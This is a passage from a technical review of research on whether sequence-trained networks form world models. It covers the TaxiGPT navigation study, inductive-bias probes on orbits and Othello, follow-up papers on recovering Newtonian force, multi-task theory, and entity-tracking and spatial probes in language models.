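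To test this, the researchers kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved the goal. When the goal was up to four moves away, 98% of pairs passed. When it was more than 60 moves away, 17% passed, although the network still had the right intersection at the end of both routes in nearly every case. Longer continuations offer more chances to fail, but they can't fully explain the drop. In the three most distant groups of goals, the share of pairs that passed fell from 70% to 40% to 17%, even though the continuations were about equally long, at 83 to 86 moves.

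This changes what the test measures without making the test wrong. The network does accept different continuations after equivalent histories, but it was a mistake to infer that it had failed to merge those histories at the start.

### How much a repair restores

If the map is sound and the position signal is the weak point, strengthening the signal should help. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction of the true intersection at layer 11 after every move and reran all three tests.

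| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair improved results in every test, which supports their explanation, but many rides still failed, especially those with detours, where more than a quarter went wrong. Some of these failures may remain because the repair strengthens the signal at one layer without removing the noise. Detoured rides can also fail without an illegal turn because the network stops in the wrong place, as it did in about a tenth of rides before the repair. But these results don't rule out that other parts of the network contribute to the failures, or that the map has flaws that show up only on unusual routes.

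TaxiGPT also couldn't make the repair by itself. A separate program followed the taxi on the true map and supplied the right intersection after each move, in effect giving the network an explicit record of the state.

### Is it a coherent world model?

Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model by what the whole system accepts, and by that definition TaxiGPT still fails, because it makes illegal turns whatever its activations contain. But their diagnosis that the network is far from having the right street map no longer holds up. Position errors could also explain the distorted map they drew from its routes. Drawing a new map from the repaired rides would be a good test of this.

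The result makes most sense if we separate state from transitions. TaxiGPT has learned the transitions well, but its estimate of the state is unreliable in situations that its training almost never included. Prediction depends on both, so I would call TaxiGPT a good world model of Manhattan for rides like those in training, but an unreliable one for long rides that are still far from their destination, even though the network's weights contain the same map in both cases.

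Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. A correct map is of little use to a passenger if the driver sometimes misreads it. But Vafa and colleagues were also interested in learning the structure of an unfamiliar domain from a trained network, and a faithful map would be valuable for that even if the network navigated unreliably. However, Beckmann and colleagues used the true map to find the one inside the network. They had to know where the taxi was to average the activations for each intersection, and those labels wouldn't exist in a domain that nobody has mapped.

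### Networks trained on shortest paths

The older criticism stands for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to these and to two smaller networks trained on random walks:

| Network | Intersections read with 90% accuracy | Intersections where edits usually work | Streets recovered by probe | Long rides with no illegal turn | Detours completed | Compression |
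|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random walks (TaxiGPT) | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, smaller network, next-latent objective | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.56 |

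The figure of 12.7% makes the first network look slightly worse than it is, because it depends on reading positions from averages. In a separate comparison on that network, a trained probe found the right intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averages. But edits along the probe's directions changed the next turn correctly in only about a fifth of scenes. The network therefore contains much of the information about position, but in a form that has little control over what it does. Both shortest-path networks have a working goal compass, which was off by 23 to 26 degrees when the researchers steered with it. Neither network has much of a map, but on short, direct trips the compass may be nearly all a network needs.

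Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on grids of 16 places whose names changed with each example. They erased the activations at every past direction word before a given layer, then tested whether the network could complete a loop. In a network trained on random walks, accuracy on all but the shortest loops was near zero when they erased the directions early and 100% when they erased them at the eighth layer or later. By that layer, the network had computed its position. Networks trained to find shortest paths depended on the direction words through all 12 layers. Further training with random walks as input made one of them generalise better but didn't change this dependence. The networks also had different tasks, so the difference in routes may not be the only cause.

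Random walks help by covering many possible states, but they don't always cover enough. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a language model to write plans, which are sequences of valid actions from a starting state to a goal. They found that plain random walks kept undoing their own steps, so they also used walks that never revisited a state. Training data that covered more of the possible states generally produced better models of the domain than optimal plans did. Emami and colleagues also found a milder case of TaxiGPT's problem. Some models' output probabilities barely separated valid from invalid actions, while a linear probe on their activations separated them well. The obvious remedy for TaxiGPT is to include more long rides to distant goals in the training data, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest.

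### Training a network to predict its own next state

The last row of the table belongs to a network that Teoh and colleagues trained with their added objective, next-latent prediction. Ordinary training puts no pressure on a transformer to summarise the past, because attention can look up any earlier token when it becomes relevant. Next-latent prediction adds that pressure with a second, much smaller network, p, which sees only the transformer's current final-layer activations and the next token, and has to predict the activations that follow:

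ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Training penalises the difference between ĥₜ₊₁ and the real hₜ₊₁. For a taxi, the activations after a turn must therefore follow from the turn and the activations before it, as in a transition rule. The small network has no access to earlier moves, so hₜ must already contain anything that will matter later. After training, the transformer works without the small network.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, hₜ contains everything in the history that bears on the future. This is because the activations give the probabilities of the next token, the activations and that token give the next activations, and so on to the end of the sequence. However, hₜ may also contain information that doesn't matter. Activations that stored the entire list of moves would satisfy the theorem, and two routes to the same corner could then lead to different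 activations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good compression score. In practice, the objective seems to favour compact codes. By a standard measure, the number of dimensions the activations effectively use fell from 160 to 53 for Manhattan.

The effect on the map is clearest for streets, where the probe's score rose from 81.9% to 94.8%. In long rides, the network with the added objective had the wrong intersection on 0.24% of moves, compared with 0.56% for the same design without it. Behaviour improved less, with detour success rising by only one percentage point in a harder version of Teoh and colleagues' test that used the least likely legal turns instead of random ones. The intersection directions overlap slightly more in the network with the added objective than in the ordinary network, so less overlap doesn't explain why it has the wrong intersection less often.

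Both smaller networks outperform TaxiGPT on the behavioural tests, although they have 384 activations at each position instead of 1,600 and their maps are no better overall. This shouldn't count as evidence that smaller networks navigate better, because these two trained for six passes through the data and TaxiGPT trained for one.

The small network p may be useful on its own. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with this objective to track five shuffled objects over 12 rearrangements. The transformer failed on longer sequences, as expected from the shortcuts described earlier. But when they used p instead after the first rearrangement to update the state one step at a time, it was still more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 rearrangements.

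## Transfer to new tasks in the same world

The tests so far measure how well a network does what it practised in training, such as predicting a legal move or turn. A good world model should also help with new questions about the same world. Kepler could predict a planet's position by continuing its ellipse. Newton's laws gave the same ellipses, but people could also use them to work out things the ellipses alone didn't show, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks that predict sequences well can also handle new questions about the world behind those sequences, and concluded that they mostly can't. Later papers dispute how much the test shows and whether a few changes to training would reverse the result.

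### The inductive bias probe

A few examples always fit more than one rule. If someone labels the log 00 with 0 and the log 01 with 1, the label might depend on whether the lamp is on, on the last symbol, or on whether anyone pressed the button. Every learner has to prefer some rules to others, and this preference is its *inductive bias*. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a model of the lamp should prefer rules that depend only on the lamp's state.

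Their *inductive bias probe* isn't a probe in the sense used so far, because it looks at what a network does after further training and never reads its activations. For a domain with a finite number of states, it has five steps:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Label 100 input sequences according to the states they lead to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
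4. Record the copy's answers to other inputs.
5. Repeat this for 100 datasets, starting from the same trained network each time.

The examples may leave some states without a label, so the test doesn't score accuracy. It checks whether the answers follow the states. Let φ(x) be the true state after input x, and m_D(x) the answer of the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

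D-IB = 1 − P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

R-IB (for *respecting* state) is how often two inputs that lead to the same state get the same answer. D-IB (for *distinguishing* state) is how often two inputs that lead to different states get different answers.

Take four logs of the lamp. It is off after 00 and 11, and on after 01 and 10. There are four ways to label the two states, and a network might answer like this:

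| Label for off, label for on | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of logs share a state (00 with 11, and 01 with 10), which gives eight comparisons over the four rows. The answers agree in six of them, so R-IB is 0.75. The other four pairs have different states, which gives 16 comparisons. The answers agree in 12, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. A network whose answers depended only on whether the lamp was on would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, since random labels give two different states the same label half the time. This network instead groups 11 with 01 and 10, the logs that leave the lamp on, so it is biased towards sorting logs by whether anyone pressed the button.

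Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to do well on both, as with compression and distinction in the 2024 taxi study. The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so it makes no difference whether a network encodes Othello discs as black and white or as mine and yours.

### Planets without gravity

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They wrote each system as a sequence of up to 1,000 positions, spaced either a week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a transformer could treat positions as tokens. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

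The model predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, the researchers used a more general version of the probe. It measures how well a model's answer to one input predicts its answer to another across many datasets, and compares this with the same measure for an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state. The labels in these datasets were linear functions of the state. After fine-tuning, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

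The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. In the first test, they used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The predicted forces at the other points were poor, in both size and direction. An oracle with the same labels, which copied the force from the two most similar labelled states, did well.

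In a larger test, the network had to predict only the size of the force. It trained on 9,000 two-body systems and also received two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. Because the masses don't change during an orbit, those two points should have been enough to set the scale of the force, leaving the network to predict only how the force varies with distance.

To see what rule the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies:

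| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times, but three of the network's five formulas don't contain the distance.

All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, so the different formulas aren't evidence that the network contains five laws. They probably differ because no short formula fits that function well, and the search found a different bad fit each time. Vafa and colleagues interpret the result differently, writing that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Either way, the network failed to recover gravity. A second transformer, trained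 only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better, and its formula was m₁ / exp(r).

The researchers also tested three general language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which certainly had Newton's law in their training text. Each prompt contained 450 positions from a solar system and the true force at ten of them. The researchers asked for the remaining values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives the recovered formulas, which were m₁ for o3 and Gemini and 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. This evidence is weak because it covers only five solar systems, and the force varied far more between them than within most of them, so a formula containing only a mass could fit fairly well. The models are also more than a year old.

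### Frogs and Othello boards

The simplest domain in the study is a *lattice*, a row of up to five positions. At each step something moves left, moves right or stays, and it can't move past either end. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to a frog hopping along a row of lily pads and calling out each move, with the calls as the network's only input.

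Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the lattice and on Othello. Every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the lattice and at least 99% of the time in Othello. On the lattice, the inductive bias scores were high with two positions and fell as positions were added. The transformer consistently scored worst. With five positions, it had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

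In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that started from random weights and was fine-tuned on the same small datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84. So training on millions of Othello games didn't make the network any more likely to treat two move sequences that lead to the same board alike.

The low D-IB may be weaker evidence of an inaccurate board than it seems, because the test gives every board an independent random label, even when two boards differ by a single disc. A network that encodes the board square by square would tend to give such boards the same answer, which would lower its D-IB even if its board was accurate. The R-IB result is harder to attribute to the test's design, because the R-IB compares identical boards. Both scores come from a narrow set of games, 210 orderings of ten opening moves that all end in the same board. They also depend on the amount of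 fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's R-IB fell to 0.58 and its D-IB rose to 0.85.

The networks might group inputs by legal next moves instead of by board, since next-token prediction requires only the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned networks to output the board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed the same moves as the true one. They then computed D-IB separately for two kinds of pairs of different boards, and the transformer scored 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves and 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves. All five kinds of network scored higher when the legal moves differed, both in Othello and on the lattice, where every position except the two ends allows the same moves.

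The grouping is partial, because a network that encoded only the legal moves would score about zero on the second kind of pair. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, which could explain some of the gap. TaxiGPT likewise groups intersections by their legal turns, but it can still distinguish intersections within a group.

### Do the scores predict success on later tasks?

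To test whether a low score predicts failure on tasks that people care about, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three natural questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. They combined the scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reported that it correlates with accuracy on the three tasks at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. They concluded that networks with better scores transfer better.

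The paper reports these correlations without a sign, but its tables show that they are negative. Across all ten networks (five designs, each with and without earlier training on Othello), a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. The untrained recurrent network strongly affects this result, because its D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of 0.228 / 0.010 = 22.8 and its accuracy was at or near the bottom on every task. But the correlation is also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. The data don't support the claim that good scores improve accuracy, though ten networks are too few to establish that they reduce it.

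However, the same tables show that pretraining on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on the first question, from 86% to 97% on the second and from 97% to nearly 100% on the third. Something it learned from predicting moves carried over to new questions about the board.

### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning erased some of what the orbital network had learned, so the test missed it. They repeated the experiment, but kept the trained transformer's weights fixed and fitted a linear probe for force to its activations. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw input reached only 0.45, so the network must have computed much of the information that the first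 probe used. After full fine-tuning on force, as in the original test, the correlation was 0.05.

Internò and colleagues then compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The early layers barely changed, but the deeper layers, where force had been easiest to decode, changed a lot. Speed and distance became harder to decode, but mass did not. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the mass of our sun.

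Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of supernovae, which the original networks predicted badly, probes on fixed activations could recover almost nothing about the gas's internal energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, so the network learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

This reply makes a failed transfer weaker evidence that a representation is missing. But it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because they wanted to know what a network does with a new task, and people adapt networks to new tasks by fine-tuning them. If a probe can decode the force but fine-tuning discards it, the representation is of almost no use for that purpose. The narrow data can't be the whole explanation either, since the strange formulas came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different star masses.

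### Three changes that bring back the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied shortcuts) instead trace the failure to three choices in how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem, and propose a fix for each.

The first is the use of tokens for positions. Like the squares in OthelloGPT, each of the 7,000 bins starts with an arbitrary vector, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the trained network's token vectors that matched the true coordinate, and the best linear fit had an R² of about 0.86. The network's map of space was so rough that a circular orbit appeared on it as a blurred cloud. They argue that a network that can't measure distances well can't compute a force that depends on distance.

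They studied the effect of the number of bins on a simpler problem, a point that oscillates along a line. If D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times larger, and compensating for this takes about 2.2 times as much data. One remedy is to use fewer bins, and another is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens.

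This diagnosis can't be complete, because the original network predicted positions almost perfectly with these tokens, and in their replication Internò and colleagues could read the force from the deeper layers. Later layers may build a better map than the token vectors contain. Liu and colleagues themselves allow that the map could be stored nonlinearly.

Ordinary numbers bring a second problem, the accumulation of errors. When a network generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. A token always puts the planet back at one of a fixed set of positions, but a number can drift without limit, and in these experiments the planet often fell into the sun or flew away. The remedy is to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

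L = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here f is the network, ε is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The network learns to predict well from slightly wrong inputs, such as its own earlier predictions. A moderate σ of 0.1 worked best. With this noise and well-chosen settings for both methods, numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data. Without the noise, numbers could do worse than tokens when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that tokens worked better.

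These two changes made the predictions accurate but didn't produce a precise representation of force. For that, Liu and colleagues had to shorten the context, which is the number of past positions that the network can use. The reason lies in Newton's second law. With positions a short time Δt apart, the law becomes approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM · Δt² · rₜ / ‖rₜ‖³

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line at the same speed. The third is the sun's pull. A network with only two positions can get the straight line by subtraction, so the pull is the only difficult thing left to compute.

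A network with 100 positions has an alternative. Every orbit is an ellipse, so it can work out the ellipse from the points so far and continue along it, without computing a force. The linear probes found this difference (the figures are R²):

| Positions in context | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context grew from 2 to 100, the networks became steadily less Newtonian and more Keplerian. The long context also gave more accurate predictions far into the future, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

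### Does the reply rescue emergent world models?

This work shows that a general-purpose transformer can learn to compute gravitational force from positions alone, with no built-in formula for gravity. But its designers chose each remedy because they already knew something about the answer. The clearest case is the context length of two, which they chose because Newton's law is a second-order equation. Someone studying a domain with unknown laws wouldn't know which context length to use. They couldn't choose it by accuracy either, because the longer context, which leads to a Keplerian model, predicts better on the training objective.

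The remedy also depends on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' data, where GM is 1 for every orbit. In the original data, the star's mass varied and wasn't part of the input. Two positions then don't determine the third, because a planet moves differently around a heavy star than around a light one. The network would need at least one more position to infer the mass.

Liu and colleagues read force from a network's activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses force in a new task. Nobody has shown that the network with a context length of two would pass the inductive bias probe, or that editing the force it encodes would change the orbit it predicts.

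The result does support the more modest claim that prediction can produce a compact and accurate model of some kind. Liu (2026) argues this in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, using the example of someone catching a ball, who can foresee its path without knowing any mechanics. Several world models can explain the same data equally well, and a single task such as predicting orbits isn't enough to distinguish between them. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, such as predicting chaotic motion, where a network can't simply continue an ellipse. He also thinks a fixed short context would be a bad general solution, because networks have to track other things that last much longer than two steps.

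On this view, the orbital network may have failed partly because the researchers looked for the wrong model. For a given star, the ellipse and the planet's place on it contain the same information as the planet's position and velocity. But a function that is linear in position and velocity is generally not linear in the parameters of an ellipse, so Vafa and colleagues' new tasks would be harder for a Keplerian network than for the oracle. This is still a conjecture about Vafa and colleagues' network, because Liu and colleagues found the precise ellipses in their own networks, which took numbers as inputs. Even a Keplerian network would have failed at the step that made Newton's theory more valuable than Kepler's.

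The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that without suitable assumptions the correct model is "impossible to learn". That seems too strong given a later experiment by Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept tokens with 7,000 bins and a long context but changed other parts of the training. Their best network for learning forces predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and had an extra objective that made its activations for a planet change predictably from one moment to the next.

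They then fine-tuned all the networks on 25 force labels per orbit, which nearly repeats the original test, and measured the cosine between the predicted and true directions of the force. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and averages 0 for random directions. It was 0.337 for a plain network and 0.544 for the better network. Without further training, the better network also scored higher on more elongated orbits (0.508 against 0.308) and when the star's mass doubled (0.413 against 0.271).

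So better design choices help with transfer even without replacing the tokens. But 0.544 is a low score for this task, because the force always points from the planet to the star and the network receives both positions. These results also come from a single training run of each network.

### When many tasks reveal the hidden variables

Liu's suggestion of more varied tasks has some theoretical support. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, training on many tasks recovers the variables that generated the data.

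In one theoretical setup, a list of hidden variables z, each either 1 or −1, produces the observed data x through a complicated but reversible function. A *task* is any function of the data. The *degree* of a function is the largest number of variables that must be multiplied together in any one term. For two lamps, coded as 1 for on and −1 for off, the question "is the first lamp on?" has degree 1. The question "are the lamps in the same state?" has degree 2, because its answer is z₁ · z₂.

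A network can compute the output for each task directly from the data, or it can first compute a shared representation and use that for every task. Zhang and colleagues assume that training finds whichever solution has the lowest total degree. For a single task, a shared representation never lowers the total, so minimizing it does not favor finding the hidden variables. When the representation simplifies enough tasks, it reduces their combined degree by more than computing the representation adds.

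This still leaves open which representation the network finds. Suppose it represents the two lamps by z₁ and the product z₁z₂, instead of by z₁ and z₂, which loses no information. The network can then compute in one step whether the lamps match, but has to multiply its two variables to find out whether the second lamp is on. If there is one task for each lamp and one for whether they match, the degrees of the three tasks add up to 4 in either representation. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, every representation that keeps the information is equally good on average.

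The true variables give a lower total degree than the alternative when simple questions are more common. With four questions about each lamp and two about whether they match, the total is 4 + 4 + 2 · 2 = 12 for the true variables and 4 + 4 · 2 + 2 = 14 for the alternative. According to the main theorem, even a slight preference for tasks of low degree is enough for the solution with the lowest total degree to recover every hidden variable as the number of tasks grows, except that their order and signs may change.

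Zhang and colleagues also prove that working from the hidden variables can help a network generalize out of distribution. Suppose that training includes only cases where few of the hidden variables are −1, and testing includes all cases. For certain tasks, a network that works from the hidden variables makes no errors in either training or testing. A network that finds the simplest direct solution also makes no errors in training, but in testing it does worse than always answering 0.

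The design of a network also affects which functions it can easily represent. Standard networks can approximate x² closely within the range of their training data, but only by joining many straight pieces, and the approximation fails outside that range. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of these straight-piece units in a transformer with units that compute x or x². The new network made smaller errors when it predicted the motion of thrown and colliding objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes. As with the remedies for orbits, the designers already knew something about the laws, in this case that they involved squares.

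The theorem applies to an ideal learner with an unlimited number of tasks, including some whose answer is one of the hidden variables. Real training isn't guaranteed to find the lowest-degree solution, as shown by the transformers that failed to learn the lamp's parity. The ideal learner also recovers whichever variables make the common tasks simple. If almost every task is to predict a planet's next position, those variables could just as well describe an ellipse as a force.

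## States described in text or learned from a prompt

General language models train on text about almost everything, so their training is closer to the many tasks in Zhang and colleagues' theorem than training on one game or one city. They have to represent fixed facts, such as the location of Paris, which they can store in their weights during training, and new ones, such as the contents of a drawer in an unfamiliar story, which they have to work out as they process the story. Researchers have tested both kinds. They have also built worlds that exist only in a prompt, where a model can encode a state but still fail to use it.

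### Beakers in a text

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) looked for states in language models a year before OthelloGPT. The paper studied BART and T5, which each have an encoder that turns a text into activations and a decoder that writes a continuation from them. Each text in one set lists the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them, but never states the results. The researchers fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction, then trained linear probes to read the final contents of each beaker.

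The probes predicted a beaker's final contents from the encoder's activations at the words that described its initial contents. This can work because the encoder is bidirectional, so its activations at an early word can depend on later ones. The probe on T5 was correct for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for guessing that nothing had changed and 64.9% for a probe on a network with random weights. By Garg's measure, the T5 probe closed only about 30% of the gap between the random-weights baseline and perfect accuracy (10.6 / 35.1). It did better on texts from a simple adventure game, where it was correct for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8% for the best baseline. However, it got every fact about a scene right only 53.8% of the time.

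The edits are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took two texts with the same opening, one ending with the first beaker being drained and the other with the second. They ran the encoder on both, then replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker with those from the other text. The result represents two empty beakers, a situation neither text describes. If the decoder uses these activations, it should stop writing instructions that need liquid from either beaker. After the edit, 75.4% of T5's instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts.

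These results don't show that a model updates the state sentence by sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that language models instead gather the relevant facts at the last token, once the question is clear. To handle the removal of an object, the models attach a tag that suppresses the object globally. This shortcut is fragile. Tang and colleagues used it to predict several kinds of mistake, found them in the models' answers, and fixed some of them by cancelling the tag. A probe for the full state may therefore find little halfway through the text, as with the shuffled objects.

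### Where the watch is

Entity tracking means following objects as a text describes changes to them. Earlier tests suggested that it needs very large models. These tests used lists of numbered boxes and moves between them, and text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that this task is more like executing a program than reading. They wrote short stories instead and tested both people and models on them.

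In one of the harder stories, Emma puts a photo in the basket and notices a pen in the box. She moves the pen to the drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the basket. The question is where the watch is. Forty-eight people took part, with up to 40 seconds to read each story. Their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on stories like this one when they had to type the answer, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between two options. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the difficulty seems to come from the number of things to follow.

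For the base models, Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation, so guessing would score 50%. In the Pythia family of open models, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and the model with 410 million already matched people. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect at every level. Replacing the objects with invented words such as "kel" or unlikely objects such as a volcano changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't guessing from which objects usually go in which containers.

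The comparison favours the models, because attention gives them access to every word of the story when they answer, while people had to remember it. The questions also ask only where an object is, never what a container holds. In all of the paper's example stories, the answer is the destination given in the last sentence that moves the object. The contents of a beaker, by contrast, can depend on a whole series of instructions. The study shows that small models can follow an object through ordinary prose, but a local rule of this kind would be enough for that. Such a rule would also fit Tang and colleagues' finding that models gather facts at the end.

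### Maps and timelines from word statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied fixed facts in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Llama-2 models the names of places and historical figures and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. The probes predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 and years of death with an R² of 0.79 to 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models learn more than superficial statistics, and called these representations of space and time "the basic ingredients of a world model".

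Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis without a language model. A static word vector is a compressed record of which other words a word tends to appear near, and it is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe. These averages reached an R² of 0.42 to 0.59. A second kind of vector, which belongs to one Wikipedia article instead of one word, did much better. The table compares them on the places and people that have such a vector:

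| Representation | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

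Regional differences in vocabulary partly explain why word statistics contain a rough map. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places have vectors closer to the names of American universities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a more general explanation. How often the names of two places occur together depends mostly on the distance between them, and the paper proves that this is enough to produce a map in simple word-vector models. Its predictions also held for larger language models.

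A high R² is also easier to reach than it sounds. Knowing only which country each place is in, and guessing the average position of that country's places, would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, the probe's predictions for places there were worse than giving each one the continent's average position, whichever representation the probe used.

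Llama-2 still has an advantage that R² partly hides, since its median error for places is less than a third of the article vectors' error. It also has to identify which place a name refers to, whereas each article vector is already matched to the right place. Barenholtz's objection is that decoding alone can't distinguish an internal map from associations between words, which is the problem that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's "learned" condition is meant to address. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models have no such map.

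### A grid of unrelated words

One way to rule out this explanation is to invent a world that the training text doesn't describe. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a hidden grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B only the list of words visited on a random walk over the grid. Because the words were placed at random, any map of the grid that the model forms has to come from the prompt.

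The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 words of the walk and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a short walk, the words were arranged by their ordinary meanings. As the walk grew longer, their arrangement came to match the grid. In another experiment, the words were on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. Their activations were close together in the sixth layer and almost opposite by about the twenty-sixth.

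To measure the match without relying on a picture, Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*, which is low when neighbours in the graph have similar activations:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

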